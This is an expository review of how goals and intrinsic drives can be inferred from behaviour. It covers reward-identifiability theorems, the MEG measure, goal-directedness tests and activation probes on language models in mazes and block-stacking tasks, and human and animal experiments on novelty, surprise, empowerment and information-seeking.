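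Mistakes can reveal more than perfect behaviour does. A mouse that always chooses cheese over seeds and seeds over bread shows only the order of its preferences. If it instead chooses cheese over seeds with odds of 4 to 1, and seeds over bread with odds of 2 to 1, the softmax rule implies that the difference in value between cheese and seeds is twice that between seeds and bread, since $\ln 4 = 2 \ln 2$. This works only if the mouse's mistakes follow that rule.

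### When we don't know how the agent plans

Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption. They divide an agent into a reward $R$ and a **planner** $p$, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The planner includes all the agent's biases and limitations. An observer who knows the policy $\pi$ perfectly must find a pair for which $p(R) = \pi$. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, at least four pairs fit:

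| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Choose the action with the highest reward | +1 for getting cheese |
| Choose the action with the lowest reward | −1 for getting cheese |
| Go to the cheese, whatever the reward is | 0 for everything |
| Choose the action with the highest immediate reward | +1 for each move the mouse actually makes, 0 for any other |

Behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward, because any reward can be paired with a planner that ignores it and produces the observed policy.

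Observing the mouse in more environments doesn't solve this problem. A mouse that minimises $-R$ makes the same moves in every maze as one that maximises $R$. Feeding the mouse beforehand doesn't help either, because a complete policy already includes what the mouse does when it is full.

Both descriptions predict the same moves, but the difference matters to someone who wants to help the mouse. Under one, helping means giving it cheese, and under the other, it means taking cheese away. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to show how badly a helper could do. Whatever policy the helper follows, for some reward compatible with the observed behaviour it falls short of the best possible result by at least half of the largest shortfall that any policy could have.

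Scientists usually choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. If the pair fits the agent's behaviour, adding a few lines that apply the planner to the reward makes the program produce the agent's policy. No pair that fits can therefore be much simpler than the policy. But a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the policy can be described by the policy with a few lines added, so it is always among the simplest explanations.

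Simplicity doesn't settle the sign of the reward either. Turning $(p, R)$ into $(-p, -R)$ takes only two minus signs, which might make the description a few bits longer or shorter, depending on the programming language. A three-bit difference would favour one pair by 8 to 1, but not necessarily the right one. No later observation could change those odds, because both pairs predict the same behaviour.

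They also conjecture that any account of human preferences that we would find reasonable is considerably more complex than these degenerate ones. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable account would have to identify this effect as a bias and specify its size for each product. The degenerate accounts treat every choice as intended, or as unrelated to any reward, so they need no such information. The argument for the conjecture is mostly qualitative, but the result about the sign does not depend on the conjecture.

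Penalties for long descriptions rule out a goal that merely lists the agent's moves, as long as the planner is fixed. MEG fixes the planner almost completely by assuming softmax choice, but it allows $\beta$ to be negative, so $R$ and $-R$ get the same score. A researcher can require $\beta$ to be positive, which amounts to assuming that agents tend to get what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative, because it concerns what counts as rational and observation cannot establish it. People presumably share many such assumptions, since they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational.

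With enough assumptions, some kinds of irrationality can be identified. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman inferred people's preferences together with specific biases, such as planning only a short way ahead, because they had specified the possible biases in advance. False beliefs also make goals hard to infer. A mouse that goes to an empty room might like the room, or might wrongly expect to find cheese there. According to Arghal and colleagues, Alexis Bellot and others proved in 2025 that such gaps between an agent's model of the world and the world itself strictly limit what observers can infer about its goals.

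### What MEG needs the researcher to choose

Even if we accept the softmax rule, MEG depends on which outcomes the researcher records. MacDermott and colleagues point out that every deterministic policy scores the maximum for its own actions if the set of possible goals is large enough. A mouse that turns left out of habit gets the full 1 bit for "wanting to turn left". A high score for a language model producing the text it produces would also mean very little.

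Leaving out an important outcome has the opposite effect. Suppose a mouse always goes to cheddar and always avoids Stilton, and the experimenter provides each equally often. The mouse gets cheese half the time, as it would if it moved at random. If the experimenter records only whether it gets cheese, its MEG is 0. If she also records the type, its MEG for preferring cheddar is 1 bit.

The score also depends on which situations the agent encounters. For example, two mice might behave identically except at the entrance, where one turns into the left room and the other into the right. In the left room, either mouse would find the cheese at each of ten junctions. In the right room, which has the same layout, either would wander at random. The mouse that turns left scores 10 bits for cheese, and the other scores 0. A score of 0 therefore does not show that an agent has no goal.

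A goal can also score highly even if the agent doesn't have it. If the cheese is always in a yellow dish, "find the yellow dish" predicts the mouse's moves as well as "find the cheese". The two goals get different scores only once the experimenter moves the cheese to a dish of another colour.

### Means that look like ends

Agents often have to achieve one thing to get another, and MEG has difficulty telling the two apart. MacDermott and colleagues prove a theorem about this. Let $D$ be an agent's decisions, $T$ a final outcome and $S$ an intermediate one. If anyone who knows $S$ would learn nothing more about $T$ from $D$, then

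$$\text{MEG}_T(D) \le \text{MEG}_S(D)$$

Each side is the best score that any utility function over that outcome can achieve, so the agent appears to pursue the intermediate outcome at least as strongly as the final one.

To see why, suppose a mouse chooses between two rooms, and cheese then drops into the left room 90% of the time or into the right room 10% of the time. Give the mouse a utility of 1 for cheese and 0 for no cheese. Now replace this with a utility of 0.9 for being in the left room and 0.1 for being in the right room. Every policy has the same expected utility as before, so both goals make the same predictions. The same substitution works for any utility function over the final outcome:

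$$U^S(s) = \sum_t P(t \mid s)\, U^T(t)$$

A mouse that always goes left scores 1 bit for cheese and 1 bit for being in the left room, so its behaviour can't show which one it wants for its own sake.

The theorem also means researchers don't always have to wait for an agent's final goal. If an agent is working towards an outcome next week and can affect it only through tomorrow's state of the world, it will already appear to have a goal for tomorrow.

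Behaviour can distinguish a goal from the means to it if the best means changes with the circumstances. Suppose the experimenter puts the cheese in one of two rooms at random and lets the mouse smell where it is. The mouse ends up in each room half the time, so it scores 0 bits for any preference between rooms but 1 bit for cheese.

Arghal and colleagues tried a similar change on GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI. The model saw a map of a maze as text and moved towards a goal one square at a time. When a locked door blocked the way, it collected the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model picked it up in only 17% of runs, so the key seems to have been mainly a means of reaching the goal. Someone who watched only the runs with the door might have concluded that the key was itself a goal.

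But the model was still somewhat drawn to the key. In the maze without a door, 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. In another maze, which had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, it collected the key in 67% of runs. It succeeded in 71.4% of runs in that maze, compared with 75.5% when the key was absent, but with about 100 pairs of runs, this difference could easily be due to chance. The model may collect keys because they are usually useful.

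### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They support this with several variations on the example of the mouse and its cheese.

If there is no cheese to find, every strategy is equally good, so a mouse that wanders at random does as well as the best possible cheese-seeker. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that, on definitions that compare an agent with the best possible strategy, any agent is directed at anything it cannot influence. This does not follow for MEG, which is 0 for any goal that an agent's actions cannot affect, so matching the best strategy does not count as pursuing a goal when every strategy does equally well.

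They acknowledge the zero but reply that it is also the highest possible score in that maze, so all behaviours are equally directed at the cheese. That is true, but it is also a weakness, because a mouse that searches every corner for cheese that isn't there gets the same score as one that wanders about. We would say that the first mouse wants cheese, because it seems to expect to find some. MEG can represent this only if the researcher models what the mouse expects or includes trials with cheese to find.

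Another example replaces the mouse with a stone, which cannot move, so its behaviour is also as good as optimal. Because the stone has only one available action, its MEG can be at most $\log 1 = 0$. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that MEG may already handle this case.

They are less sure about a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. MacDermott and colleagues' proposition about goals an agent cannot affect requires that no causal path leads from the agent's decisions to the outcome, and a modeller might draw such a path here because the mouse moves into the hole. But the proof requires only that all policies have the same expected utility, which is true however the modeller draws the diagram, so MEG for ending up in the black hole is 0. If the modeller also records which side the mouse enters from, the mouse could score above 0 for preferring one side, but that is a different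 goal.

The problem of granularity is harder. A mouse that runs to some cheese might want that piece, any cheese, protein or relief from hunger. It might want to eat the cheese now or save it for later. A tennis player might want to win, or to win within an hour. An experimenter can test any of these distinctions, for example by replacing the cheese with cream cheese, but she can always think of another, so no finite set of tests will establish a goal in every detail. She can still rule out many alternatives and say which of the remaining ones her tests could not distinguish.

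In the last example, two mice look for the same cheese, and each one's best move depends on what the other will do. A mouse that moves away from the cheese may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. Modelling each mouse's beliefs about the other's beliefs quickly becomes too complicated to compute. A simpler approach is to treat the second mouse's policy as part of the first one's environment, and score the first as usual. The result describes how the first mouse behaves with that rival, so the researcher would have to repeat the calculation if the rival learned a new strategy. These problems make the measurement difficult and perhaps inaccurate, but not necessarily subjective.

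Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that these measures describe how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system alone. A follower of Dennett can accept this. MEG is always relative to a goal, a set of recorded outcomes and a range of situations, but once these are stated, anyone who repeats the calculation will get the same score. A mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time really is 0.28 bits per move easier to predict if we know its goal. Rajcic and Søgaard are also open to using such measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions clearly. Their argument is therefore much stronger against the idea that an agent has a single true score than against comparing particular goals.

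One proposal is to study how agents behave in realistic simulations with other agents, without first trying to define their goals. Simulations could provide the varied situations that a single maze lacks. But to predict what an agent will do in a situation nobody has simulated, we would again need a hypothesis about its goals.

### Looking inside the agent

If several goals explain an agent's behaviour equally well, its internal workings might help to choose between them. Xu and Rivera trained a language-model classifier to tell whether a model had been trained with sparse or dense feedback. It recognised models trained with dense feedback more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It also labelled a model trained by direct preference optimisation, which provides feedback once per text, as sparse about 66% of the time.

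These results are modest, and it is unclear what the classifiers detect. In a simulated taxi game, Xu and Rivera applied similar classifiers directly to the programs' policies. They changed 70 to 80 actions in each policy so that the taxi got stuck in loops, and the classifiers still rated the policies as about as goal-directed as before. When they instead altered policies at random so that the taxi stood still less often, one classifier rated the altered policies as more goal-directed than the originals. That classifier may have been detecting movement rather than purpose. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that there is no agreed list of systems with and without goals to test such classifiers on.

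Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks, then trained probes to predict from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that networks can carry out the same task in so many ways that its goal leaves no recognisable mark. But their networks only sorted points into two groups and did not act on anything. The probes also used the raw weights as input, whereas Xu and Rivera's language-model classifier used activations, the signals inside a network while it is working. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether an agent's activations reveal its goals.

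Arghal and colleagues trained probes on GPT-OSS-20B's activations to decode its location in a maze, the goal's location and the moves it planned. The probes recovered a rough map and plans several moves long. The activations contained more information about the layout and the longer plan before the model reasoned in words, and more about the next move afterwards. The model's actions were broadly consistent with the decoded information.

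A decoded map could help distinguish a strange goal from a false belief. If the model walks away from the goal but its internal map places the goal ahead of it, the model is probably mistaken about where the goal is. However, a probe can find information that the model never uses. To show that the map guides the model's moves, researchers would have to alter the map and see whether the moves change accordingly. Researchers have done this with a model trained to predict moves in the game Othello, and altering its internal representation of the board changed its predictions.

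### Unwilling or unable?

When an agent fails, its behaviour can also leave it unclear whether it lacked motivation or ability. Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B in mazes 7 to 15 squares wide. It chose the best move less often in larger mazes and in those with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. The failures therefore seem to depend on the difficulty of the task, but they don't show whether the model did its best.

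Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate willingness from ability by comparing what an agent achieves with what it could achieve:

$$\text{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{able}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

Here $R_\pi$ is the agent's result, $R_{\text{random}}$ is the result of acting at random, and $R_{\text{able}}$ is the best result possible with the agent's abilities. Suppose a mouse finds the cheese 80% of the time, but a separate test shows that it can identify the correct side by smell 95% of the time. Its score is $(0.8 - 0.5)/(0.95 - 0.5) = 0.67$. If it could identify the correct side only 80% of the time, it would score 1, because it would be doing as well as its abilities allow.

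The researchers gave language models tasks with three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%. In a separate task, each model estimated the height of a single block. The researchers then simulated how tall its towers would be if it measured blocks equally well while building.

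With four blocks, for example, a random tower averages 15 centimetres and the tallest possible averages 17. If a model's measuring skill should let it average 16.8, but its towers average only 15.9, its score is $0.9/1.8 = 0.5$.

Other tasks involved dividing blocks into two towers of similar height, and building towers despite distractions and random errors in carrying out actions. The last task combined all the others. Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task with each number of blocks. Most models did not make full use of their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. They often measured blocks fewer times when measuring was only part of a larger task. Encouraging prompts helped only somewhat. The scores were fairly consistent across tasks and agreed with other signs of persistence, such as whether a model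 rebuilt a tower after it collapsed.

The best models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored so close to full marks that the experiment could not establish whether they fell short. All eight models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about newer systems, and these tasks may be too easy to tell newer systems apart.

The method relies on the separate tasks to reveal what a model can do. If a model makes little effort in those too, the researchers will underestimate its abilities and overestimate its willingness. A model could also measure carefully in a separate task but lose track of its measurements in a longer one. This would look like a lack of effort but may be a lack of ability. The formula also takes the goal as given, so a model working hard towards something else would appear unmotivated.

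### What evidence would settle it?

No single test can identify an agent's goal, but an experiment can often decide between two specific goals by creating a situation in which they predict different actions. If an experimenter suspects that a mouse wants the yellow dish and not the cheese in it, she can move the cheese elsewhere and see which one the mouse goes to. Intervening matters because both goals predict the same action while the cheese is in the yellow dish, so more trials of that kind would not help. To test whether an agent wants a key for its own sake, she can remove the door and see whether the agent still collects the key.

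New environments are especially informative when the agent has had no chance to learn what works there. A mouse that only repeats its old turns will fail in a new maze, while one that wants cheese and can plan should adapt. But a mouse that fails may still want cheese and either lack the ability to get it or have a mistaken idea of the maze. Separate tests of its abilities, like those of Everitt and colleagues, would help rule this out.

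Internal evidence would be most convincing if it came from interventions too. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes such tests to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that store them. In a maze, researchers could change the goal's location in the agent's internal map without changing the maze itself. If the agent then took a sensible route to the new location from many starting points, this would be strong evidence that it steers by that representation. It would also count against two of the degenerate explanations, that the agent is a planner that ignores every reward or one that is rewarded for each move, since neither kind of planner needs to represent a destination.

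Even this would not show whether the agent maximises $R$ or minimises $-R$, because the same internal mechanism fits both descriptions. To choose between the two, researchers still have to assume something about how agents relate to their goals. The most natural assumption is that agents are better at achieving their goals than at avoiding them.

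## Which information-based drives do people and animals follow?

An experimenter can test whether a mouse seeks novelty or surprise much as she would test a goal with MEG. For each drive, she puts the reward that each action would bring over time into the softmax rule, then checks which drive gives higher probabilities to the moves the mouse made.

Suppose a cage has two arms. The left arm has a familiar screen that flickers at random, and the right arm has an object that the mouse has seldom seen but that never changes. After fitting both models to other mice, the experimenter expects a surprise seeker to go left 80% of the time and a novelty seeker 30%. A new mouse goes left on seven trials out of ten. Encoding its moves takes 9.2 bits with the surprise model and 13.7 bits with the novelty model, so the moves are about 22 times as likely under the surprise model. But encoding them as coin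 tosses takes only 10 bits, so the surprise model explains very little of the mouse's behaviour even though it is the better of the two.

The test also works only if the drives lead to different actions. Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty is not surprise*, asked 12 people to find a goal in a maze of images, where most wrong choices led to traps. People needed 118 moves on average to find the goal the first time, compared with about 10,000 with random moves. Novelty explained their exploration better than surprise or uncertainty did. Surprise instead sped up learning after the researchers secretly swapped two of the images. However, each action in this maze always had the same result, so any of these drives would help people avoid the traps and find the goal.

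### Do people lose interest in noise?

Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, added a region that works like a noisy television. Their maze had 61 states, each shown as an image with three disks below it, and clicking a disk led to another image. Six images formed a path to the goals. In each of them, one disk led a step forward and another led to one of two traps, from which people had to go back to the start of the path. The third disk usually did nothing, but on the fourth image it led to one of 50 further images, chosen at random. In this random region, which earned people no money, one disk always led back to the path and the other two led to another random image.

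The last three states were goals worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs. Participants knew that all three existed and had to reach a goal five times. In practice the path always led to the same goal, because the chance of reaching either of the others was about one in 100 million. The researchers randomly chose which prize each participant would find there. They recruited 63 people and analysed 57, excluding two who quit and four who took more than three times as many moves as their group's average. Of these, 21 found the 2-franc goal, 19 the 3-franc goal and 17 the 4-franc goal. Someone who had found 2 francs could reasonably keep looking for more, but someone who had found 4 francs knew there was nothing better.

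The random region separates the drives for the same reason the noisy TV does. Each click there keeps producing about $\log_2 50 = 5.6$ bits of surprise, while information gain falls towards zero. The researchers defined an image's novelty as the negative logarithm of its share of all the images seen so far. Ignoring a small correction for unseen images, one that has appeared once in 100 moves has a novelty of 6.6 bits, and one that has appeared 20 times has 2.3 bits. The region has 50 images, so each one stays rare and its novelty stays high for a long time.

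Modirshanechi and colleagues first simulated agents that followed a single drive and had no interest in money:

| Drive | Median moves to the first goal | Time in the random region over later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 57 | Falls |
| Novelty | 68 | Rises |
| Surprise | 74 | Rises, and over half the agents get stuck by the fifth round |
| None (random moves) | 236 | Stays low |

People did not match any of these patterns exactly. In the first round, they gradually spent less time in the traps and more in the random region. The random region's share of their moves rose by 7 to 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval) between the first and second halves. In later rounds, people with smaller prizes searched for longer and spent more of that time in the random region. Both measures had a correlation of about −0.5 with the value of the prize. The 2-franc group showed no sign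 of losing interest, although with 21 people the evidence for a constant search time was modest. Some people in the 4-franc group also kept returning to the random region when they had no financial reason to.

Poor memory of the maze does not seem to explain this. Each link on the path from the traps to the last image before the goal appeared in at least 75% of the maps participants drew afterwards, and 30 of the 57 participants drew the whole path.

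To compare the drives, the researchers built a model that seeks money and an intrinsic reward at the same time:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \exp\big[\beta_{\text{ext}}\, Q_{\text{ext}}(s,a) + \beta_{\text{int}}\, Q_{\text{int}}(s,a)\big]$$

Here $Q_{\text{ext}}$ is the money the agent expects an action to lead to, $Q_{\text{int}}$ is the novelty, surprise or information gain it expects, and the two $\beta$s set the weight of each. A fourth model had no intrinsic reward and explored only because its initial estimates of the money were optimistic. The researchers fitted each model to two-thirds of the participants and used it to predict the choices of the rest, repeating this until they had predicted every participant's choices.

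Novelty was the best model for most participants, and information gain came second. Novelty also came first within each of the three groups. It predicted over 40% of individual choices in the first round and over 60% in the fifth, compared with 33% for guessing. Some of that rise probably came from people returning to a goal they had already found. The procedure also passed a model recovery test with groups of 60 simulated agents.

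Modirshanechi and colleagues also simulated 1,500 agents from each fitted model and compared them with people on 43 summary statistics. The novelty seekers resembled people most closely overall. The researchers discarded 13% of the novelty seekers for taking far too many moves, compared with 18% of information seekers, 35% of surprise seekers and 42% of agents with no intrinsic reward. They had discarded 10% of the people. They stress that they had already fitted the models to these people's choices, so the resemblance was not a prediction made in advance.

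The result is stronger because the models allowed for forgetting. An information seeker could keep relearning what it had forgotten and never quite lose interest in the noise, yet novelty still predicted people's behavior better. But the models with intrinsic rewards each had 27 adjustable parameters, and the researchers describe them as summaries of the data that may not reflect how people think. The researchers also didn't test an agent that seeks both novelty and information gain, or one that seeks empowerment.

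### Do people seek control?

Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023), in *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, looked for empowerment in the online game Little Alchemy 2. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine two elements at a time to create new ones, such as lava from fire and earth. Only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations produce anything, and these can yield 720 elements. The dataset covers 29,493 unpaid players, who tried almost 4.7 million combinations. They made 158 attempts on average, and 16 players made over 10,000.

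The researchers measured the empowerment of an element by how many others it can help to create. A human leads to 83 other elements and an alien to only one, so combining clay with life (which makes a human) is more empowering than combining space with life (which makes an alien). Players can't see these numbers in advance, but they can guess that humans will be more useful. To imitate such guesses, the researchers trained two neural networks on the meanings of the elements' names and on parts of the game. One network estimated whether a combination would work and the other estimated what it would produce. The score for combining $a$ and $b$ was

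$$E(a,b) = P(\text{success} \mid a,b) \sum_e P(e \mid a,b)\, n(e)$$

where $n(e)$ is the number of elements that $e$ can lead to. The researchers used the networks' predictions only for combinations outside their training data.

The main alternative was "uncertainty", which favours elements the player has seldom used:

$$U_e = \sqrt{\frac{\log T}{t_e + 1}}$$

Here $T$ is the total number of attempts so far, and $t_e$ is the number that used element $e$. After 100 attempts, an unused element scores 2.15 and one used nine times scores 0.68. At any moment $\log T$ is the same for every element, so the score ranks elements exactly as the novelty formula $1/\sqrt{N}$ does. The study therefore tested empowerment against a measure very close to novelty.

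For each attempt, a logistic regression compared the combination the player chose with a random one they could have chosen. The best model included both drives, with a coefficient of 0.38 for empowerment and 0.22 for uncertainty. Each unit on the empowerment scale multiplied the odds of choosing a combination by $e^{0.38} = 1.46$, and each unit of uncertainty multiplied them by 1.25. Players were also more likely to continue after discovering empowering elements. They were less likely to continue after recent successes that were not empowering, perhaps because people like to stop after a success.

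But a combination that fails can't empower anyone, so players who only wanted to succeed would also appear to seek empowerment. To separate the two motives, the researchers compared successful choices only with other successful combinations, and failures only with other failures. The coefficient was then 0.08, meaning that each unit of empowerment multiplied the odds of choosing a combination by 1.08. This analysis used the game's true structure instead of the networks' predictions, so the coefficient may be on a different scale from the headline figure, but the part of the effect that success can't explain is probably much smaller than that figure. An alternative analysis that controlled for expected success gave a coefficient of 0.12.

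Players also strongly preferred elements they had just used, with a coefficient of 1.76, partly because elements from a failed attempt stay in the play area. In a version of the game without a play area, the preference was weaker, at 0.68, but still larger than the effect of empowerment. Adding this preference to the main model left the empowerment coefficient at 0.40. Empowerment therefore contributes to people's choices in this game but is not the main predictor of them.

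The clearest evidence that players look ahead comes from an experiment with two simplified versions of the game. Ninety-seven people played Tiny Alchemy, which had normal names and pictures, and 98 played Tiny Pixels, which had the same underlying structure but scrambled pictures and made-up names such as "Vode" and "Flut". Both groups earned money for new elements.

| | Tiny Alchemy | Tiny Pixels |
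|---|---|---|
| Average attempts | 466 | 159 |
| Average elements found | 89 | 28 |
| Coefficient for empowerment | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| Coefficient for uncertainty | 0.09 | 0.09 |

When the elements had no meaningful names, people still favoured seldom-used ones but no longer favoured empowering ones. They may have wanted control just as much but been unable to tell which combinations would provide it.

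*Uncertainty-driven little alchemists*, a follow-up with the same kind of game, found that children relied more on uncertainty than adults did and were less likely to seek empowerment. The difference shrank with age. A further experiment indicated that children were using a different strategy, rather than just knowing less about what can be made from what.

### Paying for information that is no use

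Players of Little Alchemy can use what they discover, so their behavior is weaker evidence that people value information for its own sake than behavior in tasks where the information has no use.

In the main task of Kobayashi, Ravaioli and colleagues (2019), participants saw two lotteries and knew that they would receive a prize from each. They could find out only one of the prizes, and their choice didn't affect their winnings. Suppose the left lottery pays 260, 280, 300, 320 or 340 points, and the right one pays 130, 170, 210, 250 or 290. Someone who wants to know their total as precisely as possible should look at the right lottery, because their total can then vary by only 80 points instead of 160, but someone who enjoys learning about a large prize should look at the left one.

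The researchers explain the second preference by **anticipatory utility**, the pleasure of looking forward to something. In their model, people savour a certain prize disproportionately more than a possible one. For example, the pleasure could be the size of the prize multiplied by the square of its probability. While the left prize is hidden, each of its five values has a probability of 0.2, and the pleasure adds up to 60. Once the participant knows the prize, the average pleasure is 300, so looking adds 240. Looking at the right prize adds only 168.

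Of the 257 people who played for gains, 140 also played a version in which both lotteries produced losses. The researchers classified them by what had a statistically significant effect on their choices:

| Lottery the person preferred to look at | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| The more uncertain one, whatever its average | 17% | 21% |
| One with a better average and more uncertainty | 49% | 17% |
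| The one with the better average, whatever its uncertainty | 18% | 20% |
| One with a better average and less uncertainty | 5% | 14% |
| One with a worse average and more uncertainty | 5% | 17% |
| No clear preference | 5% | 11% |

These people differed in which motives they followed. About half combined both motives when playing for gains, and many of the rest followed only one. Their sensitivity to each motive was correlated between gains and losses, which suggests that the differences were not just noise. The main results held in two laboratory groups and an online group. *Curiosity or savouring?* likewise found that both uncertainty and whether the outcome is good or bad affect how much people seek information.

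The figures for uncertainty don't measure it in bits. Each lottery has five equally likely prizes, so both have an entropy of $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits. Whichever prize people look at, 2.32 bits of uncertainty about the total remain, so an agent that seeks information gain in bits would have no preference. The participants who chose the more uncertain lottery must have cared about how far apart the prizes were in points, which entropy ignores.

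Most people would give up very little to learn a lottery's result early. In a separate task, Kobayashi and colleagues let 90 participants accept a lottery with a lower average payout in exchange for this early knowledge. The amount they sacrificed was small but significantly above zero.

Monkeys also give up rewards for information. In a 2015 paper, Tommy Blanchard, Benjamin Hayden and Ethan Bromberg-Martin reported an experiment in which monkeys chose between gambles for water, some of which came with an early signal of the result. The monkeys gave up some water to see the signal, although it came too late to affect what they received. In *Merits of Curiosity*, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which monkeys gave up juice for information about future rewards.

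The monkeys evidently didn't think they had to uncover the signal to get the reward. *Intrinsically motivated oculomotor exploration guided by uncertainty reduction and conditioned reinforcement* tested this by recording when they licked in anticipation of a reward. When an earlier cue had already promised one, they licked just as vigorously whether or not they had uncovered the signal. In a similar task, *Uncertainty modulates visual maps during noninstrumental information demand* found that two monkeys' interest in the signal depended on both the probability of a reward and their uncertainty about it, which resembles the mixture of motives in people.

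A more persistent objection is that useless information may resemble useful information. *An energizing role for motivation in information-seeking*, which studied people early in the COVID-19 pandemic, argues that they generally pursue information that is useful to them, even in situations where researchers had attributed their behavior to idle curiosity. In the lottery task, the information had no use by design, but participants might have sought it out of a habit that is normally useful. Giving up rewards for the information therefore shows that people and monkeys value it when they choose it, but not why they came to value it. If they choose it because good news is pleasant, they are ultimately seeking that pleasure rather than the information.

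### Why the experiments disagree

Novelty predicted choices best in the maze, but empowerment had the larger coefficient in Little Alchemy. These results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies compared different candidates:

| Study | Drives compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Modirshanechi and colleagues | Novelty, information gain, surprise, no intrinsic reward | Novelty fits best |
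| Brändle and colleagues | Empowerment, seldom-used elements, recent use, success | Several contribute, including empowerment |
| Kobayashi and colleagues | Reducing uncertainty, savouring | Both contribute, in proportions that vary between people |

The drives people follow also depend on what they know about the task. In the maze, an agent that knew the whole map would have an empowerment of $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits on the path, where the three disks lead to three different results. In the random region, two of the disks do the same thing, so its empowerment would be 1 bit. An agent that sought only one-step empowerment would therefore leave the region. But the images were arbitrary, so people couldn't foresee how many options an image would give them. People couldn't foresee this in Tiny Pixels either. In both tasks, they favoured what they had seldom encountered and showed no clear sign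 of seeking control.

Simulations support this explanation. Gruaz and colleagues placed agents with six different drives in artificial environments that they had to learn from scratch. Agents seeking empowerment explored badly because they estimated that unknown places offered few options, so they stayed where they had already been. Agents seeking novelty or information gain usually did best, but the ranking depended on the layout and on whether the aim was to find every state, learn an accurate map or visit all states equally often. If people have evolved or learned to use whichever drive works, different experiments could find different drives and all be correct.

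The formulas also differ between experiments. Empowerment is the logarithm of the number of results an agent can reliably bring about, whereas Brändle and colleagues used the number itself. Suppose one combination has a 50% chance of producing an element with 64 uses and otherwise fails, while another is certain to produce an element with 16 uses. Under their formula, the risky combination scores higher, with an average of 32 uses against 16. If the elements are scored in bits instead, the safe one scores higher, with 4 bits against an average of 3. Formal empowerment also describes the player's whole situation, not a single element. The experiment supports the idea that people create things for what they can do with them later, but it doesn't show that they maximise a channel capacity.

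Uncertainty also comes in more than one kind. *Nonlinear modulation of human exploration by distinct sources of uncertainty*, a preprint reporting experiments with 1,001 and 747 people, distinguishes volatility from stochasticity. Volatility is change that people can learn about, as when a restaurant's food changes because it has a new chef. Stochasticity is random variation, as when the same chef is unpredictably good or bad from day to day. People explored more when either kind strongly outweighed the other, and least when the two were more balanced, so exploration doesn't simply rise with uncertainty. An information seeker has good reason to explore when volatility dominates, because old knowledge goes out of date, but much less reason when most of the variation is noise.

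The preprint reports the same U-shape in five years of American stock market data, with portfolio diversity as a sign of exploration. This evidence is weaker because investors also diversify to reduce risk.

*Neural responses in macaque prefrontal cortex are linked to strategic exploration* found that monkeys relied less on the expected value of their options when exploring could improve later choices, but the effect of uncertainty on their choices did not change. They explored by giving less weight to immediate value rather than by seeking out the options they knew least about.

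In *Intrinsic recreation of moderately uncertain events in macaques* (2026), Iki, Iwaoki and colleagues gave Japanese macaques an unrewarded touchscreen game like hide-and-seek. The monkeys chose between two buttons that made a puppet appear, one with a more random position than the other. One experiment compared intermediate with low randomness, and another compared intermediate with high. When the monkeys could perceive the difference, their choices shifted towards the intermediate level, whereas a surprise seeker would choose the most random button. The result resembles Berlyne's finding that people look longest at moderately complex figures, except that the monkeys produced the uncertain events themselves. They may have preferred events that they could partly learn to predict, although a preference for moderate stimulation would produce the same choices.

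### An experiment to separate the drives

Gruaz and colleagues propose repeating the experiment of Xu and colleagues in a maze with many branches. The original maze was close to a single path, where seeking novel images leads straight towards the goal. In a maze with many branches, novelty seekers sometimes head for a rare image they already know how to reach and leave other actions untried, while information seekers test those actions. If people still behave like novelty seekers, the earlier result doesn't depend on the simple layout.

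That test should include a mixture of drives among its candidates. In the simulations, an agent that gave equal weight to novelty and information gain did nearly as well as the best single-drive agent in every type of environment. People may have arrived at a similar combination, and a comparison that allows only one drive per person would miss it.

Adding empowerment requires a different design, because participants need to know what their actions can do. An experimenter could offer four rooms, each with four buttons, explain how each one works, and pay everyone the same whatever they choose:

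| Room | Surprise per press | Expected information gain | Novelty | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any button shows one of eight familiar pictures at random | 3 bits | 0 bits | Low | 0 bits |
| Any button tosses a coin of unknown bias | 1 bit | 0.28 bits at first | Low | 0 bits |
| Any button leads to the next of many unvisited places, all shown on a detailed map | 0 bits | 0 bits | High | 0 bits |
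| Each button shows a different familiar picture | 0 bits | 0 bits | Low | 2 bits |

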